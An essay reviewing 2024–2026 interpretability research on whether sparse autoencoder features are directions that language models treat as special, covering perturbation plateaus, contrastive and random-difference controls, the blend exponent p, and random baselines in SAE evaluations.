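Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along one SAE feature at a time. In the same month, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built whole activations out of SAE features and checked whether GPT-2 small responded to them as it does to its own activations. Heimersheim was also a co-author.

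They took a real activation, listed its active features and their strengths, and swapped each feature for another that fires about equally often. They then added up the replacements at the original strengths to make a synthetic activation. In a more careful version, they also chose replacements whose angles to the strongest feature matched the angles in the original activation.

In one experiment they pushed 1,000 real activations at the input to the second layer towards various targets, and recorded the length of the push at which the last layer's activation changed fastest. The average was 20.6 for real targets, 21.7 for the careful synthetic ones, 24.8 for the simple synthetic ones and 26.2 for covariance-matched random ones, so the careful synthetic activations seem to behave much like real ones.

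However, Giglemiani and colleagues define every direction as the target minus the activation under test. These are the old difference directions, which remove part of the original. When they measured each push as a share of the distance to its target, the averages were 52% for real targets, 56% for careful synthetic ones, 57% for simple ones and 65% for random ones. Synthetic activations made from features chosen without regard to how often they fire averaged 55%. So most of the careful version's advantage came from its targets being closer to the starting point. SAE-built targets still took effect sooner than random ones, but the July 2024 experiments had shown a similar gap between real and random targets, and that gap almost vanished with mixture directions.

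This problem affects their other experiment less, because they varied the starting point and always pushed towards a random activation. Real activations had the widest plateaus. The careful synthetic activations behaved much like random ones, and the simple ones did even worse.

This is evidence that a real activation is more than an arbitrary combination of SAE features. It is weaker evidence about whether the individual directions are right. Giglemiani and colleagues did not control for which features occur together, so a synthetic activation might combine features for a cake recipe, a legal citation and a line of Python. GPT-2 might have no plateau around that activation even if every direction in it were a true feature. They also found that SAE reconstruction error explained very little of the difference, which suggests that the difference comes more from the combinations than from the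 dictionary.

They also warn about KL divergence. When they pushed activations just before the conversion into probabilities, with no layers left to correct the change, the KL curve was still flat at first and then steep. Some of the plateau shape in Lee and Heimersheim's KL curves may therefore come from the measure itself.

### Contrastive directions

None of these tests included a direction that researchers had independent reasons to consider a true feature, so a poor result for SAEs was hard to interpret. In March 2026, Ferreira da Silva, an interpretability fellow at Pivotal Research, and Heimersheim posted preliminary results from an attempt to address this problem.

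They used contrastive directions. For example, they averaged the activations for thirty prompts in English and for the same thirty in Mandarin, then subtracted one average from the other. They did the same for male and female, and for Python and Haskell. Then they rotated the activations for ten new prompts from one side of a contrast towards the other side, keeping the length of the activations fixed. They did this at an early layer of three models, Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved.

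Contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than SAE directions did. In most cases the SAE directions behaved like the random ones, which were differences between activations from unrelated web text and so resembled Lee and Heimersheim's real mixtures. It made little difference whether the SAE features were the most active on the prompt, picked at random from the dictionary, or responsive to the opposite class. The gap between contrastive and SAE directions also remained when the test used straight-line perturbations, KL divergence or a later layer.

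The response to contrastive directions reflected the intended change in output, not just disruption. In reply to a reader, Ferreira da Silva reported that pushing Qwen from English towards Mandarin by an angle of around 20° made about 80% of its output tokens Mandarin. The measured response peaked close to that angle.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim presented the SAE result as confirming the 2024 paper and as evidence that SAEs do not find the features a model computes with. This reading goes further than the 2024 paper, which reported mixed results for SAE directions and did not conclude that the model responds to them as it does to random ones.

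The March comparison also has a weakness that Lee and Heimersheim's work gives reason to check for. A push from English towards Mandarin subtracts the average English activation from an English prompt, so it removes something already there, whereas a push along an SAE feature only adds. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. In later experiments on Gemma, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied gender and wealth directions to unrelated web snippets, which have less of either to remove, and still found a larger response than for isotropic random directions.

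The concepts also differ in breadth. Switching from English to Mandarin changes nearly every word that follows, while a typical SAE feature might represent something as narrow as a legal citation. A model could use both directions and still respond far more to the language switch.

### The exponent p

In their June preprint, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared pairs of directions with blends of the two. This let them separate how strongly a model responds to a direction from whether it treats that direction as special.

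They first found how large a push along each direction alone had to be to break the plateau. Then they pushed along blends. Let x and y be the sizes of a blended push along the two directions, each divided by the size that breaks the plateau for that direction alone. They fitted the blends that just broke the plateau with the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the curve is a circle. An even blend breaks the plateau at the same rescaled size as either direction alone, so neither direction is special. If p is above 2, the curve bulges towards a square, and the even blend needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. A perfect square would mean each direction had its own threshold and the model responded only when a push crossed one of them.

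The error-correction argument predicts this behaviour. A response with p = 2 can favour at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, which is too few if the model stores more features than that.

The main results come from layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. The last column follows from the formula above.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
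| Top-activating SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | under 1% |
| Leading directions of variation | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | under 1% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | under 1% |

MELBO searches for directions with the largest effect on later layers. The random-difference directions are the most demanding control. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built them like contrastive directions, by averaging thirty differences between activations. But they paired the texts at random so that no concept separated the two sides.

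This is the best evidence for SAE directions since Lee and Heimersheim changed the baseline. The random-difference control has the same overall spread as real activations and doesn't subtract the activation under test, so it avoids both flaws they found in earlier work. The interval for SAE features lies entirely above that for this control.

The effect is only 4%, but it could be small because the directions are imperfect. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. They also tried the method on a two-layer toy network whose true features they knew. In that network, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. An SAE direction with p near 2.3 might therefore approximate a true feature fairly well. But the toy network is very unlike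 a language model, and they put little weight on its exact values.

### Can both results be right?

The March and June results are compatible, even though SAE directions looked random in one and special in the other, because p leaves out how sensitive the model is to each direction on its own.

Suppose two equally sensitive SAE directions each break the plateau at 50°, as random directions do. A comparison like the one in March would show no difference between them and random directions. But if p is 2.28, an even blend of the two SAE directions breaks the plateau at about 53°, while a blend of two random directions still breaks it at 50°. The model would then be more sensitive to the SAE directions than to their blends, but no more sensitive to them than to random directions.

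In the June experiments, the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least, measured by KL divergence. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions, but had to abandon it because some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost immediately.

The two experiments also used different SAE features. The June preprint used the 33 features that were most active in a sample of web text, out of a dictionary of about 16,000. These may be better than most. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features, and almost all of those were common ones. If SAEs trained on language models behave similarly, testing only the most active features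 will make the dictionary as a whole look better than it is.

The SAE result is also limited to one layer of one model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the contrastive experiment in five more models and at several layers, but they did not repeat the SAE experiment. They describe p above 2 as "necessary but not sufficient" for a feature, because they searched for directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

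Even "necessary" may be too strong. In a later note, Ferreira da Silva described applying the test to J-lens, an Anthropic method that assigns a direction to each token. The test indicated that these directions were not special to the model, Qwen3.6-27B. Since J-lens otherwise seems to work well, the result lowered the pair's confidence in both J-lens and their own test.

### What causes the plateaus?

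Both 2026 experiments depend on where a plateau ends, so it matters why plateaus exist. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that these plateaus, which they call stable regions, emerge during training and become better defined with more training and in larger models. This is consistent with error correction, but also with a general tendency for models to become robust to small changes, an explanation Lawrence Chan suggested in 2024.

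In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the mechanism in GPT-2 Large. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and moved gradually from one text's activation to the other's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's, changed abruptly, and then stayed close to the second's. For other pairs, it changed at a fairly constant rate.

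Where plateaus occurred, each successive layer made them flatter and the jump between them sharper. Shinkle and Heimersheim then held parts of the model fixed during the move. Fixing the attention blocks, which carry information between tokens, had little effect, but fixing the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, removed the plateaus completely. The MLPs were much more sensitive to their input near the jump than elsewhere, and this difference compounded from layer to layer.

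These findings show where the plateaus are but not what purpose they serve. A threshold on each feature could produce them, but so could any layer that pulls nearby activations together. Shinkle and Heimersheim point to research showing that image classifiers are most sensitive near the boundaries between learned categories and least sensitive around their training data.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss the related possibility that real activations lie on or near a curved surface, or manifold, with fewer dimensions than the full space. Later layers might move activations that are slightly off this surface back to it, without treating any fixed set of directions as features. A push from English towards Mandarin could then break the plateau early because it leads to another part of the surface that real activations often occupy, while an SAE feature added to an unrelated sentence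 leads away from the surface. If so, the March gap would reflect where activations lie more than which directions are features.

They reply that the difference in p remains regardless of what causes plateaus, because the model still responds differently to candidate features than to controls. This is a fair defence of the finding that some directions are special, but it doesn't establish that error correction is the reason.

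### Controls in other evaluations

Other ways of judging SAEs have had similar problems with baselines. In the best-known case, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that SAEs from trained and random models had closely matching interpretability scores. But it also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features from randomised models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties.

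Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B but froze every decoder direction at a random starting value. In one probing test, a classifier that used a single SAE feature to detect a concept scored 0.70 whether the directions were frozen or trained. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

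SAEs with frozen directions did worse than fully trained ones when Korznikov and colleagues used SAE features to change the model's answers. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. Frozen SAEs scored 0.57–0.62 and fully trained ones 0.72–0.74. The gap closed only when the directions could move, as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. This restriction is loose, because a direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. The editing results are therefore more favourable to SAEs than the paper's headline claim that random baselines match trained SAEs.

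A probe can succeed on information that no later layer uses, while a perturbation test measures only how later layers respond. So an SAE could be a good tool for finding topics in a transcript and still give the wrong list of the model's features.

The random-transformer paper accepts that SAEs may capture more in trained models than in random ones. It also suggests that even a random network preserves some of the sparse structure of language, which an SAE might describe faithfully. Korznikov and colleagues criticise the evaluations, and say that an SAE that clearly beat their baselines would provide stronger evidence of real features. They also cite several 2025 studies in which SAEs generalised poorly or did worse than expected on practical tasks.

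Anthropic has continued to develop SAEs for practical use. Its Transformer Circuits Thread describes a version trained on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. This version captures more of a transcript's high-level character and gives researchers far fewer active features to read. Anthropic's May 2026 notes include work by Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner on using features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which features will steer a model. If those connections differ greatly between features, an average over a dictionary could hide a minority of directions that the model uses.
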